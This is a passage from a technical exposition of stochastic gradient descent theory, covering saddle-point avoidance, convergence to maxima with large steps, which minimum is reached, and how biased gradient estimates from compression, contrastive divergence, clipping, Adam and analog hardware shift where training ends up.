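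With many parameters, the differences between single examples and their average complicate the analysis. The average gradient is zero at the saddle, but the gradients of single examples usually aren't, so most steps move the parameters even when they are exactly on the saddle. Each example's curvature also differs from the average. Qiu and colleagues change coordinates at each step by the weighted sum of all future curvature differences, which converges because the steps shrink. In the new coordinates, the average curvature determines how the parameters move, up to small corrections. The parameter settings from which SGD stays near the saddle forever lie on a surface of zero volume. Each step is invertible, so the starting points that lead to this surface also have zero volume.

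For SGD, the main conditions are:

- Each example's loss is twice differentiable, and its second derivatives don't change too quickly near any point.
- Each example's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and every step size is below some fixed number less than 1/L. This makes the steps invertible.
- The steps tend to zero and have an infinite sum. If they are proportional to 1/t^p and the curvature errors have a finite q-th moment for some q > 2, p must also exceed ½ + 1/q.

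If the gradients all satisfy the same bound L, the curvature errors are bounded and any p with ½ < p ≤ 1 works. The theorem rules out strict saddles as limits, but it doesn't prove that the parameters converge.

The framework also covers random reshuffling, the common practice of shuffling a data set, using every example once and then shuffling again. The examples already used in a pass determine which ones remain, so the gradient estimates are biased and earlier theorems don't apply. Qiu and colleagues treat a whole pass as a single step and prove saddle avoidance for every sequence of shuffles if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The result is about saddles of the training error, since the examples come from a fixed set.

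When the noise vanishes, the starting point has to be random, because some starting points can fail. For example, let each example's loss be ½xw², where w is the parameter and x is a bounded random number with mean −κ. F then has a maximum at w = 0, where every example's gradient is zero, so a run that starts there never moves. If a run starts anywhere else and uses small enough steps of c/(t + m), its distance from 0 grows about as fast as t^(cκ).

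### How SGD can converge to a maximum

SGD can get stuck at the maximum of the same loss if the steps stay large. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, studied the case where x takes two values with equal probability. If these are 1 and −2, their mean is −½, so F = −¼w². With a constant step size of 0.8, each update multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6.

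The average of w grows by 40% per step, but w shrinks in a typical run. In a long run, about half the factors are 0.2 and half are 2.6, so two steps typically multiply w by 0.52. The average grows only because very rare runs become enormous. In general, w converges to zero in probability if the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, which here happens for step sizes between 0.5 and about 1.28. In a simulation of 2,000 runs with step size 0.8, w gathered at the maximum.

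This example violates two assumptions of the avoidance theorems, because the step size doesn't decay and the noise vanishes at the maximum. With a step size below 0.5, the run escapes. Decaying steps can still fail if the first ones are too large. With steps of 1/t, the first step has size 1, so half the time it multiplies w by zero and the run stays at the maximum forever. The invertibility condition of Qiu and colleagues excludes this case, because it requires steps below ½ when L = 2, as it is here.

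Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other settings:

- Adding w⁴/4 to the loss creates two minima at about ±0.71. At step size 0.8, no run ended at either, although many started close to one. The violated assumptions are the same.
- AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, divides each update by the square root of the largest running average of squared gradients so far. Once that maximum stops growing, it behaves like SGD with a constant step size. With x equal to 1 or −1.1, it converged to the maximum, with or without momentum.
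- A network with one hidden unit and two weights predicts w₂(w₁x)² from the single input x = 1, while the label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. All 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.1 went to the saddle at the origin, where the error is 2.5. With a step size of 0.001 they reached the lowest error, 2.25. Besides having a constant step size and vanishing noise, this saddle has zero curvature in every direction, so it isn't strict.

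*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses the loss −χuw, where u and w are weights and χ varies between examples. Near zero weights, a two-layer linear network has this loss plus a constant and smaller terms. Each step of SGD with step size η multiplies u + w by 1 + ηχ and u − w by 1 − ηχ. If χ is 1 or −0.8 with equal probability, both typically shrink for constant step sizes between 0.25 and 1.46, so SGD converges to the saddle at u = w = 0.

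Tuning a constant step size doesn't guarantee a quick escape either. In the first example, let x be 1 or −1.01. Ziyin and colleagues' formula for the best step size up to 1 gives a typical growth rate of only 0.0000124 per step. At that rate, growing by a factor of 100 takes about 370,000 steps.

### Saddles without downward curvature

SGD with decaying steps may not escape a saddle that isn't strict, despite its noise. Musat and Boumal give the example of x³, where noiseless gradient descent can converge to the saddle at zero from the right. With noise, the outcome depends on how fast the steps shrink.

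Suppose F looks like x³/3 near zero and SGD approaches from the right. The gradient is x², so progress slows as x shrinks. With steps of 1/t, x falls only like 1/ln t and is about 0.07 after a million steps. The remaining noise typically adds up to only 0.001σ, far too little to carry x past zero to the downhill side. With steps of 1/t^0.7, the gradient alone would bring x to about 0.005 after a million steps, and the remaining noise typically adds up to 0.1σ, which is easily enough to push x past zero.

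Karatapanis (2018), in *One-dimensional System Arising in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proves the general rule. Let the gradient near the saddle have size |x|^k with k > 1, let the steps be 1/t^γ with γ between ½ and 1, and let the noise be bounded. If the noise variance also stays above a fixed positive number, SGD almost surely doesn't converge to the saddle for

γ < ½ + 1/(2k)

If γ is above the threshold, SGD converges to the saddle with positive probability, provided that it can come near the saddle on the uphill side at arbitrarily late steps. For x³/3, k is 2 and the threshold is 0.75. Flatter saddles have lower thresholds, but the threshold is always above ½, so SGD still avoids the saddle for some step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

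Pemantle's *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) covers the case k = 1, where the gradient is proportional to the distance on the uphill side. With steps of 1/n, the distance shrinks like n^(−a), where a is the slope of the gradient, while the remaining noise shrinks like n^(−1/2). The process can converge to the saddle if a < 1/2, but not if a > 1/2.

### Checking for a local minimum

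A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if the second derivatives show that all curvatures there are positive. If none is negative but some are zero, the check can be very hard. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all functions unless P = NP.

The difficulty already arises for polynomials of degree four. Take a sum of terms M_ij x_i² x_j² with fixed coefficients M_ij. At the origin, the gradient and all second derivatives are zero. Halving x divides the function by 16 and keeps its sign, so if the function is negative anywhere, it is also negative arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly if the function is never negative. This is easy to check with two variables. For example, x⁴ − 4x²y² + y⁴ rises along both axes but falls along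 the diagonal x = y, so the origin is not a minimum. With many variables, the number of combinations that might give a negative value grows exponentially.

The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that every stationary point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. Qiu and colleagues list several cases where this holds, including principal component analysis, dictionary learning, phase retrieval and low-rank matrix recovery.

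### Which local minimum SGD reaches

Pemantle's survey includes a theorem of Benaïm that applies to any minimum to which gradient flow converges from every nearby point. If SGD can come close to such a minimum at arbitrarily late times, it has a positive probability of converging to that minimum, even if another minimum is lower.

The starting point and the early steps largely decide which minimum SGD reaches. With steps of 1/t and constant noise variance, the first step contributes 61% of the total noise variance of an infinite run, and the first ten contribute 94%. On the curve x·cos(πx), the bottom of the shallow valley and the top of the hill are 0.55 apart. After 1,000 steps, the remaining noise typically totals 0.03σ. For σ = 1, the distance is about 17 times that size, even before counting the slope that pushes SGD back toward the bottom. Mertikopoulos and colleagues warn that rapidly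 shrinking steps can trap SGD at inferior minima for this reason.

A constant step size leaves escape possible, but often only after a very long time. Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, recount that with Gaussian noise the time to leave a valley grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. The theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of rare events, gives the exponent. In one dimension with noise variance σ² and a small step size η, the escape time is roughly proportional to

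exp(2ΔF/(ησ²))

where ΔF is the height of the lowest hill out of the valley. On x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, ΔF is about 0.36 for the shallow valley and 1.23 for the deep one. For η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the exponents are about 7 and 25, so escaping the deep valley takes tens of millions of times as long. Over a long enough run, SGD therefore spends nearly all its time in the deep valley.

With step sizes of 1/t, the exponent for the shallow valley grows in proportion to t and is about 71 after 100 steps. The probabilities of escape at later steps add up to very little, so a run that is in the shallow valley by then will almost certainly stay there.

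If the noise has heavy tails, a single extreme gradient can carry the parameters out of a valley. The waiting time then depends on the valley's width rather than its depth. If the probability of noise larger than x falls like 1/x^α and the step size is η, a jump of at least distance D happens about once every (D/η)^α steps. For D = 1, η = 0.001 and α = 1.5, this is about once every 32,000 steps. Dudukalov and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the time SGD spends near each minimum is proportional to the width of its valley.

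Their own theorems, for one parameter, cover shorter runs. SGD converges in probability to the minimum of the valley where it started if the noise has finite variance, the start isn't too close to a maximum, and the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η². For η = 0.001, the number of steps must be much larger than 1,000 and much smaller than 1,000,000. Starting close to a smooth maximum can delay the descent considerably.

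Noise that varies from place to place can also favour particular minima. Ziyin and colleagues constructed a function of two parameters with four minima, two sharper than the others. The noise acts only along the first parameter and vanishes where that parameter is zero, as it is at the sharper minima but not at the flatter ones. With a constant step size and strong enough noise, SGD can converge in probability only to the sharper minima.

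### Finding the global minimum with added noise

Gelfand and Mitter proved in 1991 that SGD can find the global minimum if the algorithm adds its own noise, which fades much more slowly than the gradient noise. Their update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (A/t) g_t + √(B/(t ln ln t)) w_t

where w_t is a fresh draw of standard normal noise and A and B are positive constants. Under conditions on F and the gradient noise, if B/A is large enough, the probability that θ(t) is far from every global minimum tends to zero.

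Dividing the variance of the added noise by the flow time of the step, A/t, gives a "temperature" of

(B/A)/ln ln t

The escape formula applies with this temperature in place of ησ². The flow time after t steps is about A ln t, so the temperature is inversely proportional to the logarithm of flow time. The escape rate from a valley of depth ΔF then falls only as a power of flow time. If B/A is at least 2ΔF, the rate summed over all flow time is infinite, so SGD can still leave the valley no matter how late it is. If B/A is too small, SGD can get stuck in the wrong valley.

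For A = B = σ = 1, the added noise at step 1,000,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.0006, compared with 0.000001 for ordinary gradient noise. The added noise has to fade so slowly that halving the temperature reached after a million steps takes about 10⁸³ steps. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a run of realistic length.

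## What happens when gradient estimates are biased

A gradient estimate has bias b_t if its mean, given the past, is ∇F(θ(t)) + b_t. A larger mini-batch doesn't remove a bias that every example's gradient shares.

How much harm a bias does depends mostly on its size late in the run and near stationary points:

- A fading bias tends to zero during training, for example because each estimate uses more random samples than the last.
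- A proportional bias is never longer than a fixed fraction of the true gradient, so it vanishes at stationary points.
- A persistent bias does not vanish, even late in the run or at a stationary point. If an instrument in the running example always reads 0.1 too low, the gradient θ − z is always 0.1 too high.

### The one-step inequality with bias

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, cover proportional and persistent bias with a single bound:

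‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇F(θ)‖² + ζ²

Here m is below 1, and ζ² bounds the persistent part. Suppose the noise variance is at most σ² and the step size η is at most 1/L. Smoothness gives, on average over the new example,

E[F(θ(t+1)) | past] ≤ F(θ(t)) − η∇F·(∇F + b) + (L/2)η²(‖∇F + b‖² + σ²)

Since Lη ≤ 1, we can replace (L/2)η²‖∇F + b‖² by (η/2)‖∇F + b‖². After expanding the square, the two terms with ∇F·b cancel, and what remains is −(η/2)‖∇F‖² + (η/2)‖b‖². Inserting the bound on the bias gives

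E[F(θ(t+1)) | past] ≤ F(θ(t)) − (η/2)(1 − m)‖∇F‖² + (η/2)ζ² + (L/2)η²σ²

Unlike the cost of noise, the cost of persistent bias is proportional to η, like the progress itself, so smaller steps don't improve the ratio between them. Adding up the inequality over a run with varying step sizes, the average of ‖∇F‖², weighted by step size, is at most

(2(F(θ(1)) − F*) + Lσ² Σ η_t²) / ((1 − m) Σ η_t) + ζ²/(1 − m)

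Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, the first fraction goes to zero, leaving ζ²/(1 − m). This floor can't be lowered in general. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a bias that satisfies the bound with equality and cancels the gradient at points where ‖∇F‖² = ζ²/(1 − m), so SGD does not move on average there.

A purely proportional bias, with ζ = 0, leaves no floor. The Robbins–Siegmund argument still works, with a smaller subtracted term, so F converges almost surely. The bias only increases the number of steps in the bound, by a factor of 1/(1 − m) when there is little noise and by up to 1/(1 − m)² when noise dominates. For m = ½ these factors are 2 and 4.

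Gradient compression can cause a proportional bias. When several machines train one model, they can reduce communication by sending only the k largest of a gradient's d entries, by absolute value. Those entries account for at least k/d of the gradient's squared length, so m is at most 1 − k/d. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 while keeping 1% of the entries. It reached about the same training error as without compression, but took longer.

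The bound on m assumes that the compressed gradient has no noise. Suppose the first entry of a gradient is always 0.5 and the second is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Keeping only the entry with the larger magnitude always discards the first, so the compressed gradient averages to zero although the true gradient is (0.5, 0). Noise in one parameter can therefore stop progress in another.

### A constant bias in steep and flat directions

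Near a minimum θ* with curvature λ, an estimate with constant bias b averages to λ(θ − θ*) + b. This is zero at θ* − b/λ, so SGD with decaying steps converges there instead. The distance from the minimum is b/λ, and the excess error is half the curvature times its square:

b²/(2λ)

For b = 0.1 this gives:

| Curvature λ | Distance from the minimum | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
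| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |

The same slight bias increases the generalisation error 100 times as much in the flattest direction as in the steepest. The gradient is weak in a flat direction, so the parameters have to move far from the minimum before it balances the bias.

Noise can hide the bias for a while. With ideal steps of 1/(λt), noise adds about σ²/(2λt) to the excess error. After σ²/b² steps, whatever the curvature, this has fallen to the amount the bias adds. For σ = 1 and b = 0.1, that takes 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, noise adds only 1% as much as the bias, and a longer run barely reduces the error. With constant steps, noise can hide the bias indefinitely. In a ten-parameter simulation by Ajalloeian and Stich with a constant step size of 0.01, a small bias visibly raised the level where the error settled only when they switched off the noise.

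Steps that are too small for a flat direction slow the drift caused by bias as well as progress towards the minimum. With steps of 1/t and λ = 0.01, a run that starts at the minimum has moved only about 1.3 away from it after a million steps, out of an eventual 10.

No algorithm can remove a persistent bias from the gradient estimates alone. Estimates with mean λ(θ − θ*) + b could be biased estimates for a parabola with its minimum at θ*, or unbiased estimates for a parabola with its minimum at θ* − b/λ. Both cases produce identical data, so telling them apart requires extra information, such as a bound on the bias or a separate measurement of F.

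If the gradient stops growing far from the minimum, it may never become large enough to offset a constant bias. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that is quadratic near zero and equal to |x| beyond distance 1. Its slope for x > 1 is 1, so with a bias of −2 the average estimate is −1 and SGD moves right forever. Decaying steps don't prevent this, because they are required to add up to infinity, so the bias can carry x any distance. The bound on the gradient still holds, since the gradient never exceeds 1, but F grows without limit.

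### How many steps it takes to reach the floor

Reaching the floor takes only finitely many steps. Let B bound the length of the bias, let Δ be the excess error at the start, and take m = 0. Leaving out constants, Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem says that SGD brings the average of ‖∇F‖² down to order ε + B² within

ΔL/(ε + B²) + ΔLσ²/(ε² + B⁴)

steps. Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, prove a lower bound of the same form. It covers every algorithm that leaves a parameter at zero until some gradient estimate has a nonzero entry for it, which includes SGD started at zero. They build a function whose parameters form a chain, where each gradient estimate reveals at most one new parameter, and only with small probability. An algorithm must uncover the whole chain before the gradient can become small.

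With noise, SGD takes on the order of 1/B⁴ steps to reach a gradient of length B, whether or not the estimates also have a bias of length B. The bias therefore doesn't slow SGD's progress towards a gradient of length B, which is the floor the bias sets. For ΔL = σ = 1, getting there takes on the order of 10,000 steps for B = 0.1 and 100 million for B = 0.01.

Shyam and Bullins also studied algorithms that use noisy, biased estimates of second and higher derivatives. When the bias is at most of order ε, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε³ queries, which is optimal. For a constant bias B, a different method needs only on the order of 1/ε², and derivatives beyond the second can help, though they can't when the estimates are unbiased. The method still guarantees only a gradient of order ε + B, so the extra derivatives reduce the number of queries but don't remove the B term.

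### The limiting neighbourhood in general

The bound on the average gradient allows occasional large gradients, however late in the run. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, bound what happens at every sufficiently late step of almost every run. They assume that the steps tend to zero and have an infinite sum, that the noise averages out over windows of flow time, and that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Let B now be the upper limit of the bias's length late in the run. If F is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then:

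- the gradient's length is eventually at most of order B^(1/2);
- F is eventually within order B of its value at some stationary point;
- the parameters are eventually within order B^r of a stationary point, for some r between 0 and 1 that depends on F.

The constants depend on F and the region, but not on the bias. For a parabola these rates are too pessimistic, since the distance is B/λ and the gap in F is B²/(2λ). But they must also hold for flatter minima. For F = θ⁴/4 the gradient is θ³, so a bias of 0.001 moves the limit by 0.1.

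The result weakens if F is only p times differentiable. With d parameters, p must exceed d, and the bound on the gradient is then of order B^(q/2), where q = (p − d)/(p − 1). For 10 parameters and 19 derivatives, q is ½ and the bound is of order B^(1/4).

A large enough bias can also remove a valley. On the curve x·cos(πx), the hill to the right of the shallow valley has a maximum slope of 1. A bias of −0.1 moves the bottom of that valley by only about 0.015, but a bias of −1.1 outweighs the slope everywhere on the hill and carries the parameter over it into the deep valley.

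Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, prove that the parameters stay bounded rather than assuming it. They use Robbins–Monro steps and require the average update to change at a limited rate and to push the parameters back strongly enough when they are far from the target. The loss with slope 1 above fails this last requirement. When these conditions hold, for any chosen distance, a small enough bias ensures that the parameters almost surely end up, and stay, within that distance of the target.

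### When a fading bias does no harm

If the bias tends to zero, Tadić and Doucet's B is zero and so is the floor. The gradient then tends to zero however slowly the bias shrinks, provided that the parameters stay bounded. The Robbins–Siegmund argument doesn't require bounded parameters, but it does require η_t‖b_t‖² to have a finite sum. With steps of 1/t, a bias that shrinks like 1/t^β meets this condition for every β > 0.

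*Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (Song, Weissmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition to keep the run inside a region where the excess error is at most a constant times ‖∇F‖², so that every stationary point there is a global minimum. The steps shrink like 1/t^κ with κ between ½ and 1, the average length of the bias shrinks like 1/t^β, and κ + β must exceed 1. The sum of η_t‖b_t‖, which limits how far the bias can push the parameters in total, then has a finite expected value. For any probability below 1 chosen in advance, the run stays in the region with at least that probability if the initial steps are small enough. If it does stay, F almost surely converges to its minimum.

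The bias has to fade only on average over runs. This matters in Song and colleagues' application, which is controlling a system with unknown dynamics. One of their methods computes each gradient from a model fitted to all the data so far, so unlucky early data can affect the bias for a long time.

Fading without harm to the limit is not the same as fading without harm to the speed. For convex functions that meet the same condition on the excess error, Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove that steps of 1/t^γ with γ < 1 and a bias of 1/t^α give an excess error of order

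1/t^γ + 1/t^(2α)

The bias leaves the convergence rate unchanged if α is at least γ/2. In the paper's simulation with steps of 1/√t, a bias of 1/t^(1/8) slowed convergence, while a bias of 1/t^(1/4) had no visible effect on the rate.

Bias can increase the error by a constant factor even when it leaves the rate unchanged. In the running example with σ = 1, steps of 1/t and a bias of 1/√t, the estimate is the mean of the numbers minus the mean of the biases, and the mean of the biases is about 2/√t. The mean squared distance is then about 5/t instead of 1/t, so the run needs five times as many numbers to reach the same accuracy.

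Many fading biases come from applying a nonlinear function to a random average. If a quantity is estimated by the mean of N samples with variance s², the square of that mean overestimates the square of the quantity by s²/N on average. Surendran and colleagues note that Monte Carlo gradient estimates usually have a bias of order 1/N. Using t^α samples at step t therefore gives a bias of order 1/t^α. With α = ¼, step 1,000,000 uses only about 32 samples.

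*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (Chen and Luss, 2018) studies networks that learn from graphs. The exact gradient for one node may require data from its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, up to the whole graph. Sampling a few nodes in each layer takes much less computation but gives a biased gradient. Chen and Luss prove that for strongly convex functions the squared distance to the minimum still shrinks like 1/T over T steps, if the samples are large enough to keep the relative error of every gradient estimate below a multiple of 1/T. This condition is demanding because the error from a sample of size N usually shrinks like 1/√N, so a run of 1,000 steps would need samples of order a million. The condition also limits the noise as well as the bias, although decaying steps would average out the noise anyway.

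### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

With one parameter, a continuous bias is always the derivative of some function, so biased SGD minimises F plus that function. With two or more parameters, the bias may not be the gradient of any function. If an update direction is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first entry with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of its second entry with respect to the first. For the direction (−y, x), these derivatives are −1 and 1, so it is not a gradient. Following this direction leads in a circle around the origin, and no function can decrease all the way around a closed loop.

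The minima of F = ¼(x² + y² − 1)² form a circle of radius 1. If the gradient estimates have bias (−y, x), the gradient brings the parameters to the circle and the bias then moves them around it forever. F stays at its minimum, but the parameters don't converge. With steps of 1/t, each lap takes 6.28 units of flow time, so the total number of steps grows by a factor of about 535 per lap, and someone watching the run could easily mistake such slow movement for convergence.

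Contrastive divergence, a method for training energy-based models, has updates of this kind. Such a model gives each possible observation x an energy E(x; θ) and the probability

p(x) = e^(−E(x; θ))/Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible observations. The loss −ln p(x) has the gradient

∇E(x; θ) − (the average of ∇E(x′; θ) over x′ drawn from the model)

With 100 binary variables, the average runs over about 10³⁰ combinations. A Markov chain, which changes an observation at random in small steps, can produce samples from the model, but only after it has run long enough that its state barely depends on where it started. Contrastive divergence starts the chain at the training example and stops it after a few steps, often just one. The sample therefore still resembles the training example, which biases the gradient estimate.

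In the running example we can calculate this bias. Let the model be a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and let each step of the chain keep a fraction a of the distance from θ and add enough fresh noise to hold the variance at 1. After k steps, the contrastive divergence estimate averages to

(1 − a^k)(θ − μ)

The true gradient is θ − μ, and the bias is proportional to it. For a = 0.9, one step of the chain gives 10% of the true gradient and ten steps give 65%. SGD still converges to μ, but more slowly.

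Convergence is less assured in more complicated models. Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, found that contrastive divergence does not compute the gradient of any function. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, analysed the one-step version for restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one visible and one hidden layer of binary units. They proved that its average update is not the gradient of any function, and constructed a penalty term that makes training cycle indefinitely. They also showed that, for a large class of penalties, the average update is zero at some parameter setting, but this does not guarantee that SGD reaches that setting.

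The contrastive divergence update is a gradient for some models but not others. *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (2016) recounts that for Boltzmann machines without hidden units, the one-step version with random updates follows the gradient of a pseudo-likelihood, a substitute for the likelihood. In *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, Omer and Michaeli (2020) describe the general method as a game in which a classifier is trained to detect whether the chain has been reversed in time. The classifier changes along with the model, which is consistent with the finding that there is no fixed objective.

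Contrastive divergence can converge even without an objective. If the data come from the model with parameters θ*, running the chain from data points at θ* leaves their distribution unchanged. The two averages in the update then cancel, so the bias at θ* is zero. *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, contrastive divergence on fresh examples converges at the same rate in the number of examples as unbiased methods. If the model can't represent the data exactly, the averages generally don't cancel and the bias can persist.

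### Finite differences and truncated backpropagation

Sometimes one can measure F but not its gradient. A finite difference estimates the slope from two nearby values:

(F(θ + τ) − F(θ))/τ

On a parabola this is the exact slope at θ + τ/2, so SGD converges to a point τ/2 below the minimum, whatever the curvature. With many parameters, one can instead move in a random direction u drawn from a normal distribution and multiply the measured slope by u. Ajalloeian and Stich quote a bound by Nesterov and Spokoiny on the squared bias of this estimate:

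τ²L²(d + 3)³/4

For L = 1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.055 with 10 parameters and about 25,000 with 1,000 parameters. This is a worst case; on a parabola, the bias is zero because opposite directions cancel. In general, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of F, which averages F over random displacements of size τ, so SGD still has an objective, but it differs slightly from F.

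A smaller τ reduces the bias but can increase the noise. If the two measurements have independent errors of variance s², dividing their difference by τ gives a variance of 2s²/τ². To converge to the right point, τ must then shrink, but more slowly than the steps. For example, τ = 1/t^(1/4) works with steps of 1/t, because the squares of η_t/τ_t still have a finite sum. Using the same fresh example for both measurements usually avoids this increase in noise, since most of the error cancels. Paul and colleagues prefer a fixed τ and accept a small persistent bias, because shrinking τ can slow learning in practice.

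Truncated backpropagation introduces bias in models that process long sequences. Backpropagation computes a gradient by tracing the loss back through every earlier calculation, and the truncated version stops after K steps to save time and memory. If a parameter's effect on the model's state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the full gradient sums 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, and the first 10 terms make up 65% of the total. That share falls to under 10% if the factor is 0.99.

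Truncation only slows descent if all the terms have the same sign, but it can reverse the step if early and late effects differ in sign. Suppose raising a parameter lowers the loss by 1 immediately but raises it by 0.1 at each of the next 20 steps. The full derivative is +1, so SGD should lower the parameter. Truncating after the first five of those steps gives −0.5, so SGD raises it.

### Gradient clipping

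Gradient clipping limits the length of each gradient estimate so that a single extreme example can't move the parameters too far. If there is one parameter and the noise is symmetric, the clipped estimate has the same sign as the true gradient on average. If the noise is skewed, the average clipped estimate can have the opposite sign, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

Suppose the gradient is −1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1. The mean is

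0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = +0.1

so SGD should lower the parameter. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 turns the +10 into +1 and leaves the −1 as it is. The mean becomes

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8

and the average step now raises the parameter, eight times as fast as it should fall.

In the running example, these are the gradients at θ = 0 when the source produces 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The source's mean is −0.1, but clipped SGD converges to 0.89, which raises the expected error from 5.45 to 5.93. That limit minimises a loss other than F, one that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Someone who regards the −10s as measurement errors may prefer this limit.

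Averaging gradients before clipping reduces the bias. At θ = 0, the clipped mean of 10 gradients averages −0.05, which still has the wrong sign, while the clipped mean of 100 gradients averages 0.099. Raising the clipping threshold C also reduces the bias. If the gradient's mean square is finite, clipping changes the mean by at most the mean square divided by C, so the bias fades to zero as C grows without limit.

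### Where Adam converges

The Adam optimiser scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. For each parameter it keeps two running averages:

u_t = β₁u_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

It then moves the parameter by −η_t u_t/√v_t, apart from a correction for starting both averages at zero and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 or 0.999.

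The bias arises because the same gradient enters both averages. A large gradient increases u_t, but it also increases the number that divides u_t, so it counts for less than its full size. In the extreme case where each gradient is divided by its own length, the −1 and +10 of the clipping example become −1 and +1, and the mean is again −0.8. Adam divides by an average over many gradients, so its bias is much smaller.

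*Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) defines an "Adam vector field", the average direction in which Adam moves from each point when the steps are small. Adam converges to points where this field is zero, and these are typically not stationary points of F. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this mismatch is when the loss is the squared distance between θ and the data, as in the running example up to a constant factor, and the data take only two different values. With β₂ > β₁² and suitably decaying steps, Adam converges to the minimum for every mini-batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which here means that the two values are equally likely. Plain SGD converges to the minimum whether or not the data are symmetrically distributed.

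Suppose the data are 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If Adam uses one example per step, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, its limit is about 0.0996 instead of 0.1, according to a first-order expansion. The rare 1s produce the largest gradients, so Adam gives them slightly too little weight. The shift is smaller than the average error from noise in the mean of half a million numbers drawn from this distribution.

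For strongly convex F and bounded data, and assuming that the parameters stay bounded, Dereich and colleagues prove that Adam's typical distance from the minimum is at most of order

(1 − β₂)/M + √η_t

for large enough mini-batches of size M. Decaying steps remove the second term but not the first. With M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, the first term is 1/640 and, leaving out constants, dominates only once the step size falls below about 0.0000024. They give a range of 0.0000006 to 0.001 for common step sizes, so the bias is often smaller than the ordinary error but not always.

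The bias arises only when the gradients are noisy and the same gradient enters both the numerator and the scaling. It disappears with exact gradients, which correspond to data with a single value. It also disappears if the scaling uses only earlier gradients and the numerator has no running average, because the scale is then fixed before the new gradient arrives. Surendran and colleagues define two related methods, Adagrad and RMSProp, this way. Under their assumptions, both converge to stationary points of smooth non-convex functions if the gradient estimates themselves have no persistent bias.

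### Hardware that turns noise into bias

Analog chips can store parameters as physical quantities, such as the conductance of a component, and change them with electrical pulses. The components usually respond more strongly to pulses in one direction than in the other, and the difference depends on the current value. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias*, model the average update for one parameter as

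−η(s(θ) E[g] + a(θ) E[|g|])

where s is the average of the two responses and a is half the difference between them. At a minimum of F, g averages to zero but |g| does not, so noise pushes the parameter towards the value where both responses are equal.

In the running example, suppose that downward changes are multiplied by 1 + 0.1θ and upward changes by 1 − 0.1θ, so that the two are scaled equally at θ = 0. If μ = 1 and the noise is normal with σ = 1, the average of |g| near the minimum is about 0.8, and the parameter settles where θ − 1 + 0.08θ = 0, at about 0.93. With σ = 2 it settles at about 0.86. Decaying steps don't change these limits, because they shrink the useful and harmful parts of the update equally. Larger mini-batches move the limit closer to the minimum at θ = 1, because they reduce the average of |g|. With 100 examples per step and σ = 1, the limit is about 0.99.

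Wu and colleagues show that, in general, SGD on such hardware approximately minimises F plus a penalty proportional to the gradient noise. Their alternative, Residual Learning, adds a second set of parameters to absorb the remaining error, and sets up the problem so that both responses are equal at the correct values of these parameters. The hardware then pulls the parameters towards their correct values, and for strongly convex F the method converges to the true minimum.

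The correction requires extra steps. Let κ be the ratio of the strongest to the weakest response. The bound on the excess error after a given number of steps grows like κ⁴, and Wu and colleagues prove that it must grow at least like κ². For κ = 2, these factors are 16 and 4. The best possible dependence on κ is still unknown.

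## When examples repeat, drift or respond to the model

The convergence theorems assume that every example is a fresh draw from one fixed source. In practice, people reuse their data, sources change over time, and predictions can influence the outcomes being predicted.

### Why a second pass is biased

By the second pass the parameters depend on every example, and a random draw from the n old ones gives a gradient that averages to ∇F_n(θ). As an estimate of ∇F(θ), it has the bias

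∇F_n(θ) − ∇F(θ)

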